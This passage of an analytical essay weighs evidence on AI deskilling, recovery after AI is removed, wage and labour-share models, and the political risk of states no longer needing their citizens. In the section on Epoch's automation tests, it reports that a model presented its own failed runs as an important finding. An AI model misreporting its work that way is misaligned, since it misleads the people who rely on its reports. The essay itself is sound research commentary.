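Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing recovery. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is slightly different from the Polish study's measure. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.

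| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors look slightly better at the end, but that difference almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few colonoscopies in the final phase. On average, the colonoscopies in the final phase took place four to six months after those in the AI phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss seen in Poland may fade once doctors stop using AI.

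This is plausible, but the trial doesn't show that the Norwegian doctors recovered lost skill, because nobody measured how well they worked unaided during the months when they were using AI. The experienced group found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is also compatible with a moderate loss, since it ranges from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a slightly smaller one is still plausible. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase, too few to say much about any of them.

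Other evidence from medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, that directly tested clinicians' skill after exposure to AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools randomised trials, confirms that trainees find more adenomas while the AI is on, but none of those trials tested the trainees later without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) did look at later performance in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, and found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it. The study compared only six endoscopists, but its result is a reason not to assume that learning with AI always leaves people less capable.

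### Students who lost access to GPT-4

Unlike the Polish doctors, who had a skill to lose, students who rely on AI may never acquire one, though they may end up equally dependent. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey.

The preprint, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Only the practice differed between classes:

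- Control classes used their textbooks and notes.
- "GPT Base" classes could also use a chat program much like ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.
- "GPT Tutor" classes could use a version of the same program that had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, with instructions to give hints and not answers.

GPT Base raised students' practice scores by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower in the exam than the control classes. The difference was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the control average was 0.32. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores.

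Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a crutch, and that the program's errors were not the main cause of their worse exam results. Because it gave the right answer only about half the time, the researchers had checked whether students did especially badly in the exam on the kinds of problem it tended to get wrong. Students who had used GPT Base did not think that they had learned less or done worse in the exam.

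The GPT Tutor result shows that much of the harm came from how the students got help, and that a fairly simple change could prevent it. It does not show whether students recover from the harm, because the exam came straight after the practice and nobody reported testing whether the GPT Base students caught up over the following months. They may well have caught up, since a teacher could cover the same topics again, but that is also an assumption.

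### What later experiments found

Researchers have since run many similar experiments, with mixed results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports harm in a series of experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on a dozen fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI got 57% right, compared with 74% for those who had not, and they skipped more problems.

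Part of that gap may have come from a design flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but they could miss such people if the AI gave them the answers. In a second experiment, they tested everyone beforehand, and the gap narrowed, with 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

Later scores seemed to depend on what people had asked the AI for. Those who mostly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right, those who asked for hints got 76%, and those who didn't use the AI got 89%. Participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well beforehand. The final problems came within minutes of losing the AI, and nobody's pay depended on getting them right. Irritation, rather than a loss of ability, could explain some of the drop in scores, and that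 part might pass within hours.

Other experiments from 2026 found no harm. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which about half of 153 students were randomly given early access to AI support. Their homework scores rose by 2.6 points. On a midterm exam without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the other students averaged 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) likewise reports no sign that people did worse immediately after losing AI, and a modest gain among the less educated.

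*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found a clear benefit from studying with AI. On a later test taken without AI, students who had studied without it got 56% of answers right, and those who had studied with it scored about 7 percentage points higher. A smaller advantage remained a week later.

These results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on whether AI replaces practice or supports it. GPT Tutor is evidence for this, as is *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), in which participants who received feedback on how they were using their AI assistant later did about as well unaided as people who had never had AI. If this is right, no single figure describes how much skill people lose to AI, and averages from one product or classroom will not carry over well to another.

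Studies in which people choose whether to use AI are harder to interpret. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. But people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help, so the difference may not be due to the AI.

A few studies cover longer periods. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. They estimate that taking up AI raised homework scores but lowered scores in closed-book exams and later entrance exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Students did worse in supervised tests on the kinds of maths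 problem that AI could easily do for them, but appeared to do better when unsupervised.

Neither study assigned AI at random, so other changes in students' lives might explain some of this. But the studies make it less likely that the short experiments measured only a few minutes of annoyance. They also show how a harm can become hard to undo even when people's ability to learn is intact. A student who does badly in an entrance exam may be able to learn the material in a month, but may have to wait a year to retake it.

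These two long studies concern students who could still use AI, so they can show that a harm lasts while people keep using it, but not whether people recover when they stop. To learn that, researchers would need to take AI away from one group, leave it with another, and test both several times over the following months alongside people who had never used it. The third group matters because, as Heydari points out, testing people after they have used AI doesn't reveal what they would have learned without it. For example, a trainee who stops using AI might return to last year's level but still be a year behind trainees who never used it.

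### Firms, outages and bans

Companies provide the clearest examples of reversing delegation to AI. In each case, we can ask who recovered, how quickly, and at what cost.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia was the quickest to reverse its redundancies, doing so within weeks. The staff can hardly have forgotten how to do their jobs in that time, so the case is reassuring about the bank's ability to notice a mistake but gives little evidence that it could rebuild a lost skill.

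Ford is a better test, because expertise had left the company. Its recovery effort took three years and 350 hires, and seems to have worked. Ford kept using the AI tools once the veterans had reprogrammed them. It recovered the quality of its cars, or at least of its new ones, and enough expertise to supervise the software. Nobody outside Ford knows how well its engineers would do without the tools.

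The evidence of recovery at Klarna is that the company resumed hiring, which shows that it was willing to pay for people again. Its recovery is still partly an assumption without a measurement of whether customers got the old quality of service back and how long that took.

These firms recovered by keeping, hiring or promoting people who already had the necessary skill, without needing anyone to regain it. The experiments with doctors and students, by contrast, test what individuals can do but not whether an employer could replace them. A firm can therefore recover fully while its former staff do not, and the reverse is also possible.

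Service outages and bans could be useful tests because people lose access to the AI whether or not they are ready. The firms that chose to go back probably expected to succeed, but an outage also affects firms that would never have tried. Most outages are short, though. If a chatbot goes down for three hours, an accountant can do something else and finish the report in the evening. The lost hours give some idea of how much people rely on the service, but they are too few for anyone to relearn anything.

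A ban on an AI tool can last long enough for researchers to see whether people regain skills they lost by relying on it. Italy's data protection authority, for instance, blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. But ChatGPT had been released only a few months earlier, so few people can have lost much skill to it. People can also get round a ban by using a rival product or disguising their location. If their output dips and then returns to normal, output figures alone won't show whether they recovered their old abilities or found another AI. A more informative test would be a ban today on every comparable tool, in a workplace where people had used AI daily for years, with someone checking the quality of their work in the first week and again after several months.

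Without such tests, how fast people can switch AI off is a risky guide to how fast they could recover. Heydari notes that an organisation can change who does a task much faster than it can change who is able to do it. A hospital can turn off its polyp detector in a second, but if its doctors have lost some of their skill, they will need practice to get it back. Some of the harm in the meantime will fall on patients.

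Organisations can make recovery easier by never letting the skill lapse. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US aviation regulator has advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot, so that they can still fly the aircraft when it fails. Airlines that follow this advice give up some of the convenience they paid for. The advice works only if someone insists on it while the autopilot is performing well and manual practice looks least necessary.

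It also assumes that pilots once learned to fly by hand. Ford's veterans had gained their experience before the company turned to AI, and the Polish endoscopists had practised for almost 28 years on average. A student who used GPT Base instead of learning a method has no earlier ability to fall back on. If many junior engineers and doctors now learn in the same way, firms will find it harder to recover as the older generation retires, even if the tools get no better. That need not happen if they learn with something closer to GPT Tutor. We can't tell from the experiments so far which is more common at work, because they mostly follow people for an hour or a week, and it takes years to train an engineer.

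## How competition from human workers limits harm, and when the limit fails

A firm that delegates badly can recover as long as people who know the work are still available and worth hiring. Their availability also limits how much harm bad delegation can do. Suppose an insurer pays $5 for an AI system to process a claim and would pay a clerk $30. The insurer will tolerate mistakes that cost it up to $25 a claim. If they cost more, it would save money by going back to clerks, and it probably will once it has noticed the problem and the savings justify the trouble of switching. While clerks are available, the software supplier also can't charge the insurer much more than $30 a claim.

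Premise 2 relies on this kind of competition, which limits some harm but not all of it. The insurer counts only the mistakes it pays for. If the system wrongly rejects a claim and the customer gives up, the insurer saves money. Customers can switch insurers, but only if they realise what happened and another insurer does better. The limit also loosens as AI gets cheaper. If the price per claim falls from $5 to $1, the insurer will tolerate $29 of mistakes per claim, even though the system works no better.

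Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to expect human workers to become an even weaker alternative to AI. First, employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, but few equivalent costs for AI systems. The second reason, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, is that once AI looks likely to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the skills it requires. Clerks, for example, could become scarce because people expect software to replace them, even if the software isn't yet good enough.

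If AI eventually does the job better and more cheaply by every standard the insurer cares about, competition from human clerks will no longer limit harm. Claimants might still get good service, because insurers could replace one AI system with a better one, but no people need be involved in providing it. The worry about gradual disempowerment is that much else depends on people being needed, including how governments treat them.

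### Why states have needed their people

Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need human labour and cooperation. A government needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has shaped basic features of modern states. A government that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies whose investment in education helped turn them into democracies two generations later.

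Even a totalitarian government needs soldiers and police, which restrains it in two ways. If it does too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse an order. AI could weaken these restraints if taxes came mainly from AI profits, and if surveillance systems and autonomous weapons did much of the work of the police and army.

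It is hard to tell how much of a government's good behaviour comes from needing its people, and how much from elections, courts or the decency of officials. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the need may matter more than elections do. But nobody has ever seen a government that didn't need its people, so the same history also fits the view that constitutions are the main reason governments behave well.

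The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which relies largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, and less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that people in such states engage less with politics because they pay little tax, and that the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. They expect a state that relies on AI profits to become less responsive to its citizens in a similar way.

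Oil states are a useful but limited comparison. Many were autocracies before they had oil, so oil may not be the reason their citizens have little say. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil in the 1960s and still is, but it kept taxing its citizens and relying on their work, so it does not show what happens to a democracy that needs neither. Autocratic oil states also still rely on people as soldiers and officials. No oil state has removed most of its dependence on people, so AI could have a much larger effect than oil.

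Oil states are also better evidence about citizens' political influence than about their living standards. Some treat their citizens generously. A state funded by AI profits might too, and its citizens could be comfortable but have no way to object if the generosity ended.

### A model in which wages rise and then collapse

If people keep their influence partly because the economy needs their work, rising wages may not mean that their influence is secure. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages can rise for years as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything.

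They treat all work as a large collection of small tasks. People can do every task, and machines can do a growing share of them. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another, much as a hospital can't make up for a shortage of surgeons by hiring more cleaners.

A small version of the model has one unit of labour (*L* = 1) and ten units of machinery, or capital (*K* = 10). A unit of either gets the same amount done on any task that both can do. Let *b* be the share of tasks that machines can do. As long as labour is scarce enough that people do only the remaining tasks, output *Y* satisfies

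1/*Y* = *b*²/*K* + (1 − *b*)²/*L*.

The wage is the output that one more unit of labour would add, which is ((1 − *b*)*Y*/*L*)². The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, is the wage times *L*, divided by *Y*.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
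| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation makes workers more valuable. When machines can do half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, so each automated task has 20 units of machinery and each human task has only 2 units of labour. Human work is the bottleneck, so an extra worker adds a lot. When machines can do 90% of the tasks, each automated task has about 11 units of machinery and each human task has 10 units of labour. People are then hardly scarcer than machines, and an extra worker adds little. Once machines can do more than 10/11 of the tasks (about 91%), there are more people than the remaining human tasks need. Some of them work alongside machines on the same tasks, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

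The labour share gives an earlier warning of danger to workers than wages, because it starts falling long before wages do. Wages more than quadruple, and even with 80% of tasks automated they are higher than at 50%. Over the same stretch, the labour share drops from 91% to 38%.

A fall in the labour share is not a very precise warning of collapse, because the share can also fall without a collapse following. In the table, it falls from 100% to 91% while wages more than triple.

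The same equation shows how workers could lose the leverage that striking gives them. If half of them stopped work, output would fall by 48% when machines could do 50% of tasks, but by less than 5% when machines could do 95%, because the remaining workers could cover nearly all the tasks that still needed a person. A strike by every worker would still halt the economy, because machines could not do every task. So workers could remain indispensable as a group after most had become individually replaceable, but they would have to strike almost unanimously to use that leverage.

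### What the illustration assumes

The table depends on several simplifications. All workers are identical and can move freely between tasks. Any machine can do any automated task exactly as well as a person. Markets are competitive, and automation creates no new kinds of task. The formula also fixes how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Korinek and Suh also consider a harsher case, again with ten units of capital, in which tasks are even poorer substitutes for one another. In that case, wages keep rising until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%.

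The assumption of fixed capital matters most. In reality, automation makes it profitable to build more machines, which makes workers on the remaining human tasks scarcer again. If capital doubled to 20 units while automation went from 70% to 80%, the wage would rise to 7.7 instead of falling to 3.7. The labour share would still fall, from 65% to 56%. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation and prove that fixed capital gives the lowest path wages could take. But if machines can do every task, wages collapse to the same level however much people save.

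They also simulate four futures in which capital does grow, starting with a labour share of 66%:

- **Business as usual.** Each year, machines take over 1% of the tasks that still need people. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise forever.
- **Full automation in 20 years.** Wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. Output later grows by 18% a year.
- **Full automation in 5 years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
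- **A burst of automation.** Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but others remain out of reach. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

The fourth future matters to the question of permanence because it includes a severe loss that reverses itself. The economy comes to need people again without anyone planning it. The model doesn't cover whether people would also regain any political influence they had lost in the meantime. A government that didn't need its citizens for several years might use that time to make their loss of influence permanent.

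Korinek and Suh extend the model in two ways, one that lowers wages and one that may raise them. If land and minerals are in fixed supply and earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and by year 25 workers earn no more than machines. If AI also automates research, productivity may grow so fast that wages soar, even as the labour share declines. They think both effects are likely, but have no model that combines them. Wage forecasts therefore depend heavily on which effect is stronger, which nobody knows yet.

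### How close AI is to replacing human work

Korinek and Suh begin their simulations with 61% of tasks already automated. They chose this figure because it gives a realistic labour share, not because they measured it, and it presumably includes a lot of work that machines took over generations ago. So we can't use the model to judge how close the real economy is to a collapse in wages, and have to look at what AI can do.

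Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether AI could do its staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026, the best two models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

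A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two newest, met the standard for employees.

Hong and colleagues point out that models may have reached October's average of 65% by meeting the easier criteria, and that someone still has to find and fix every mistake. The average therefore doesn't measure what share of the staff AI could replace, or how close it is to replacing them. Scores could rise for some time with little effect on employment, until the work is good enough to use without checking. Basic charts have already reached that point, and Epoch now partly automates making them. Epoch also dropped that task from the test, so the average understates what AI can do.

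Freelance work provides a broader test. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent, using Claude Fable 5, did so on 15.8% of projects, about six times the best result when the index first came out (2.5%). AI still failed on most projects, but Anthropic has released better models since.

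Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more impressed by the newest models. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He explicitly excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. His view is compatible with Epoch's results, because a model can be as good as an expert at most of the tasks in a job and still need an expert to catch its mistakes.

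Competition from humans still limits the harm AI can do in most occupations, though it may last longer in some than in others. The model gives a reason not to wait for AI that can do everything, because if capital doesn't keep up, most workers could lose their bargaining power while a tenth of all tasks still need a person.

### What the labour figures can tell us

The American figures look a little like the middle of the table. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly pay in nonfarm businesses, after inflation, was 0.7% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Total hours worked were up 0.2%, so employers as a whole had not cut back on human work. But workers received 52.7% of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

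Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a different government measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Kulveit and colleagues use a third measure when they say that the US labour share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Because the measures differ, the three figures don't show that the share suddenly dropped by ten percentage points.

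A falling labour share is also weak evidence about AI in particular. It was falling in the United States long before ChatGPT existed, and economists have blamed foreign competition and the growing power of large companies, among other things. As the share fell recently, nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% in a year, which could reflect automation, higher prices or both. The labour share also falls slightly in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, while wages rise steadily.

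Growth might distinguish these futures better. In the simulation with full automation in 20 years, output ends up growing by 18% a year. American productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures are noisy, and the average since the end of 2019 has been 2.3% a year, almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. There is little sign so far that machines have taken over most human work. That is reassuring about the present, but it is weak evidence about the future, since wages in the same simulation also looked healthy in its early years.

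### Would people keep a valuable role anyway?

Some economists would object that people will always have work, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from her legal work. Similarly, even if AI were better than people at everything, it might be profitable to use AI where its lead was greatest and leave the rest to people.

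Comparative advantage guarantees people work, but not a good wage. A lawyer hires a secretary because her own time is limited. If she could copy herself for less than his salary, she would have the copy do the typing. In Korinek and Suh's model, when machines can do almost every task, everybody still has a job but earns only what a machine would cost for the same work. If the computing needed to replace an hour of human work cost 50 cents, nobody would pay a person much more than that for the hour. Low unemployment would therefore be poor evidence that people were still hard to replace.

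Whether people could live on such a wage depends on what it would buy. If automated research made most goods extremely cheap, 50 cents might buy a lot. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making basic necessities unaffordable even in a rich economy. And even a comfortable wage would give workers little influence if an employer could replace any of them with a machine for the same price.

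### Could people live off the machines they own?

People might not need wages if they owned the machines. Output in the illustration rises from 1 to 11 as wages fall back to where they started, and the extra income goes to whoever owns the capital. Korinek and Suh imagine a single household that represents everyone and owns all the machines, so it gets much richer as its labour loses value. But most people own little capital and live mainly on wages, pensions or benefits. Governments could change that by giving everyone shares.

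*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues from the history of the landed aristocracy that ownership would not be enough. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Because the new industries needed enormous investment, the aristocrats should have been in an ideal position. Yet within one or two centuries, they went from dominating society to being minor or irrelevant, often without any violence.

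The essay's main explanation is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Land gave a fairly predictable return, and its owners couldn't expand it much. Factories were riskier, but they earned more and could grow, so industrialists who started with far less overtook the landowners. AI could similarly create new kinds of capital, such as computing power or the AI systems themselves, that outgrow what people own today. Countries where aristocrats kept control also tended to industrialise less and lose out to those where they didn't.

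This is a good argument against relying on today's assets, but a weaker argument that humanity as a whole would lose out. The aristocrats lost their position to other people. For everyone to lose out in a similar way, AI systems would have to own the new capital or control it in practice. Kulveit and colleagues think that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. A more ordinary possibility is that people keep their shares but can't follow what AI managers do with the companies. People can also spread their money across new industries more easily than they could in 1800, although that doesn't help those who have no money to invest or can't buy shares in the companies that matter.

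Property rights also need enforcement. Shareholders can collect dividends because courts and police protect their claims, partly because the state depends on people like them. If the state stopped depending on them, it might still honour their claims for a long time, out of habit or principle. But their ownership would then depend on the state's good behaviour, so it could not guarantee that behaviour.

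### Jobs kept for people, and money from the state

A society could also reserve some work for people even when machines could do it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. Slowing automation more generally would have the same effect. In one of their simulations, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts to hold automation back in year 14. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it forgoes almost all of its potential output.

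If reserving jobs for humans held a country back, it would find it hard to keep up with countries that didn't, so these reservations might not last. Korinek and Suh add that reserving jobs could come to seem indefensible. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer, it would be hard to justify to a defendant that he must have a more biased human judge to preserve employment. Some robots might also become so convincing that customers couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a person.

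The kind of jobs a society keeps for people matters as well as the number. A million human waiters would do more for wages than a few thousand human judges and legislators, but the judges and legislators would do more to preserve people's control over the state, provided they made the decisions themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians still hold office but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

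Redistribution would avoid some of these costs, because the state could share out the proceeds of a fully automated economy. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, which uses the same four simulated futures, concludes that they differ so much that governments need policies they can adapt. A tax on AI profits that paid every citizen an income would fit that advice fairly well, since the payments could rise if wages fell and shrink if wages recovered.

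Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. Governments that tax their citizens depend on them, which gives citizens economic influence over the state. If citizens instead lived on payments from the government, they would lose that influence, and the government could threaten to cut off anyone who opposed it.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many no longer work and live largely on money from the state, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them because they vote. This suggests people can keep their influence for decades after employers stop needing them, as long as elections still decide who governs. But pensioners paid taxes for most of their lives, and their children and grandchildren still do. Nobody has yet seen how a state would treat pensioners if it didn't need working people either.

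## Why studies of single users and firms can miss economy-wide feedback

The example of pensioners comes from countries where most younger adults still work. Most field evidence about AI has a similar limitation, because it comes from one hospital, school or firm at a time, while the rest of the economy changes little.

Suppose a company replaces 200 call centre staff with AI. The city has plenty of other employers, so most of the 200 find similar jobs within a few months. The company's sales don't fall noticeably, because its former staff were a tiny share of its customers. If the software works poorly, the company can hire people again. A researcher who followed the company and its former staff would correctly report a mild, reversible harm.

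If every employer in the country did the same thing within two years, the 200 people would be competing with hundreds of thousands of others for work, and the firms that would otherwise have hired them would be cutting staff too. Households would have less to spend, so sales would fall even at firms that kept all their workers. The researcher was right about the single company, but multiplying that finding by the number of companies doesn't give the national result, which is known as the aggregation problem.

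### Effects that cancel out of a comparison

Researchers usually measure the effect of AI by comparing people or firms that use it with others that don't. This works only if one firm's results don't depend on whether other firms adopt AI, a condition statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. If adoption harms users and non-users equally, the harm cancels out of the comparison.

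In an invented example, each of 100 firms could replace staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $5 million. A firm's displaced staff find no other work and cut their spending by $6 million a year, spread evenly across the 100 firms. For simplicity, each dollar of lost sales reduces a firm's profit by a dollar.

| Firms that have automated | Change in an automated firm's profit | Change in a non-automated firm's profit | Gap |
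|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$4.94m | −$0.06m | $5m |
| 50 | +$2m | −$3m | $5m |
| 90 | −$0.4m | −$5.4m | $5m |
| 100 | −$1m | none left | none |

A study that compared firms that had automated with firms that hadn't would find a $5 million benefit from AI whether one firm had automated or 90. That is the right figure for a manager deciding whether to automate. But once 84 firms have automated, every firm is worse off than it was before any of them did.

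Reversing automation is also harder for one firm than for all of them together. When all 100 have automated, a firm that rehired its staff on its own would lose another $4.94 million a year. If all 100 rehired together, each would gain $1 million. The firms could therefore reverse the change collectively, provided they can agree to do so.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes a model by Falk and Tsoukalas with the same basic mechanism, in which each firm keeps all of its payroll savings but bears only a fraction of the lost consumer spending. Neither their model nor the table measures what AI has done. The table also leaves out what AI suppliers and shareholders do with their extra income. If they spent it on the same firms' products, sales might not fall. Lower prices and new businesses could make the effect on everyone else positive, so a study of single firms can err in either direction.

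People's influence could decline in a similarly invisible way. A government loses little tax revenue if one company stops employing 200 people. If most companies made similar cuts, the government might depend much less on taxing wages and so have less reason to serve wage earners, which would weaken the implicit alignment between states and their people. Workers at firms that had never used AI would lose as much influence as anyone else, so comparing firms would not reveal the loss.

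*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that experiments on AI at work can establish cause and effect, but mostly measure individuals' productivity and leave out how firms' reactions change employment and wages across a market. Job advertisements, official records and labour surveys cover whole markets, but make it much harder to tell what AI caused. Running an experiment on whole markets is one way to avoid this trade-off.

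### A French experiment that measured harm to bystanders

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) tests for displacement in a French job-placement programme unrelated to AI. Private agencies gave intensive help to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. Critics of such programmes suspected that the people who got help took jobs that others would otherwise have had.

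The experiment had two stages of random assignment:

1. Each of 235 local labour markets drew a share of eligible job seekers to receive an offer of help, which was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
2. Within each area, a lottery decided which job seekers got the offer.

An ordinary trial would have had only the lottery. Because some areas drew 0%, this one could also measure how job seekers fared when nobody nearby was getting help.

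Among people unemployed at the start, those who received an offer of help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than those in the same areas who didn't. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in the 0% areas. Most of the programme's apparent benefit therefore came from the comparison group doing worse. Compared with the 0% areas, an offer raised the chance of having a long-term job by only about 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

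Only about a third of those offered help accepted it. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 people who accepted, 36 found long-term jobs because of the programme, while 48 of the 2,300 untreated job seekers around them missed out on one. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the programme did more harm than good, but they are compatible with no net benefit. Comparing only treated and untreated job seekers in the same areas would have suggested a gain of 57 jobs. After a year, even the advantage over untreated neighbours had disappeared.

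Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In areas with high unemployment, people without help who were still looking for work after the 2008 recession began were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a long-term job than they would have been without the programme. Elsewhere, there was no clear sign of displacement. A test run only in good times might have suggested that the programme did not harm other job seekers. A study of AI could mislead in the same way if displaced workers do well while most employers are still hiring.

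The experiment is more convincing as a demonstration of the method than as a precise estimate. If job seekers were taking one another's jobs, displacement should have risen with the share of people offered help, but it did not clearly do so. This may be because eligible graduates were only 19% of young job seekers, so even raising the share from 25% to 75% changed the odds for less than a tenth of those competing for jobs. The effects also appeared mainly among men, which Crépon and colleagues had not expected and could not explain.

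A government could study AI in much the same way, by randomly choosing towns and subsidising AI for a different share of firms in each. Researchers could then see what happened to wages and hiring at firms that got no subsidy. They would still miss effects common to all the towns, such as changes in national tax revenue, election campaigns and the price of AI, because no experiment can provide a comparison country that neither uses AI nor is affected by its use elsewhere.

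### How calm can leave less to fall back on

Even correct measurements of a whole economy can be reassuring while risk is growing. In *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, the economists Brunnermeier and Sannikov show how this can happen when financial markets are calm. In their model, experts borrow from households to expand businesses that they run better than the households would. The experts' own wealth acts as a buffer against losses.

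A small loss does little damage when experts have a large buffer, since they can pay themselves less for a while. After a large enough loss, they have to sell assets, which lowers prices, shrinks their remaining wealth, and forces them to sell more. When the outside world seems safe, experts borrow more and keep a smaller buffer, so a smaller shock can start this spiral. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the volatility paradox, and note that the 2008 financial crisis followed the Great Moderation, an unusually stable period.

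In the model's main numerical example, reducing the outside shocks to a hundredth of their original size barely lowers the maximum volatility generated within the financial system, from 6.6% to 6.3%. A moderate reduction lengthens the expected time before the economy enters a crisis, but the largest reduction cuts it to about an eighth. Smaller shocks don't make crises mild, but they still have benefits in the model, because the share of time in which experts no longer hold all the assets falls from 14% to 3%.

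For AI, the buffer would be the people and skills that a society needs to manage without it. If an AI system for air traffic control fails once a month, its operators will keep plenty of trained controllers on duty. If it fails once in ten years, they may see little reason to pay for them. The safety record would improve while the ability to cope with a failure shrank, and incident counts would show only the improvement.

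The buffer may also be smaller than it looks from inside any one organisation. If ten manufacturers all planned to hire back the same engineers, an auditor could approve every plan and still miss that only one would work. Brunnermeier and Sannikov similarly argue that limits on how much profit banks pay out should depend mainly on the banks' combined wealth. A well-funded bank can weaken the system by paying out money when the others are short.

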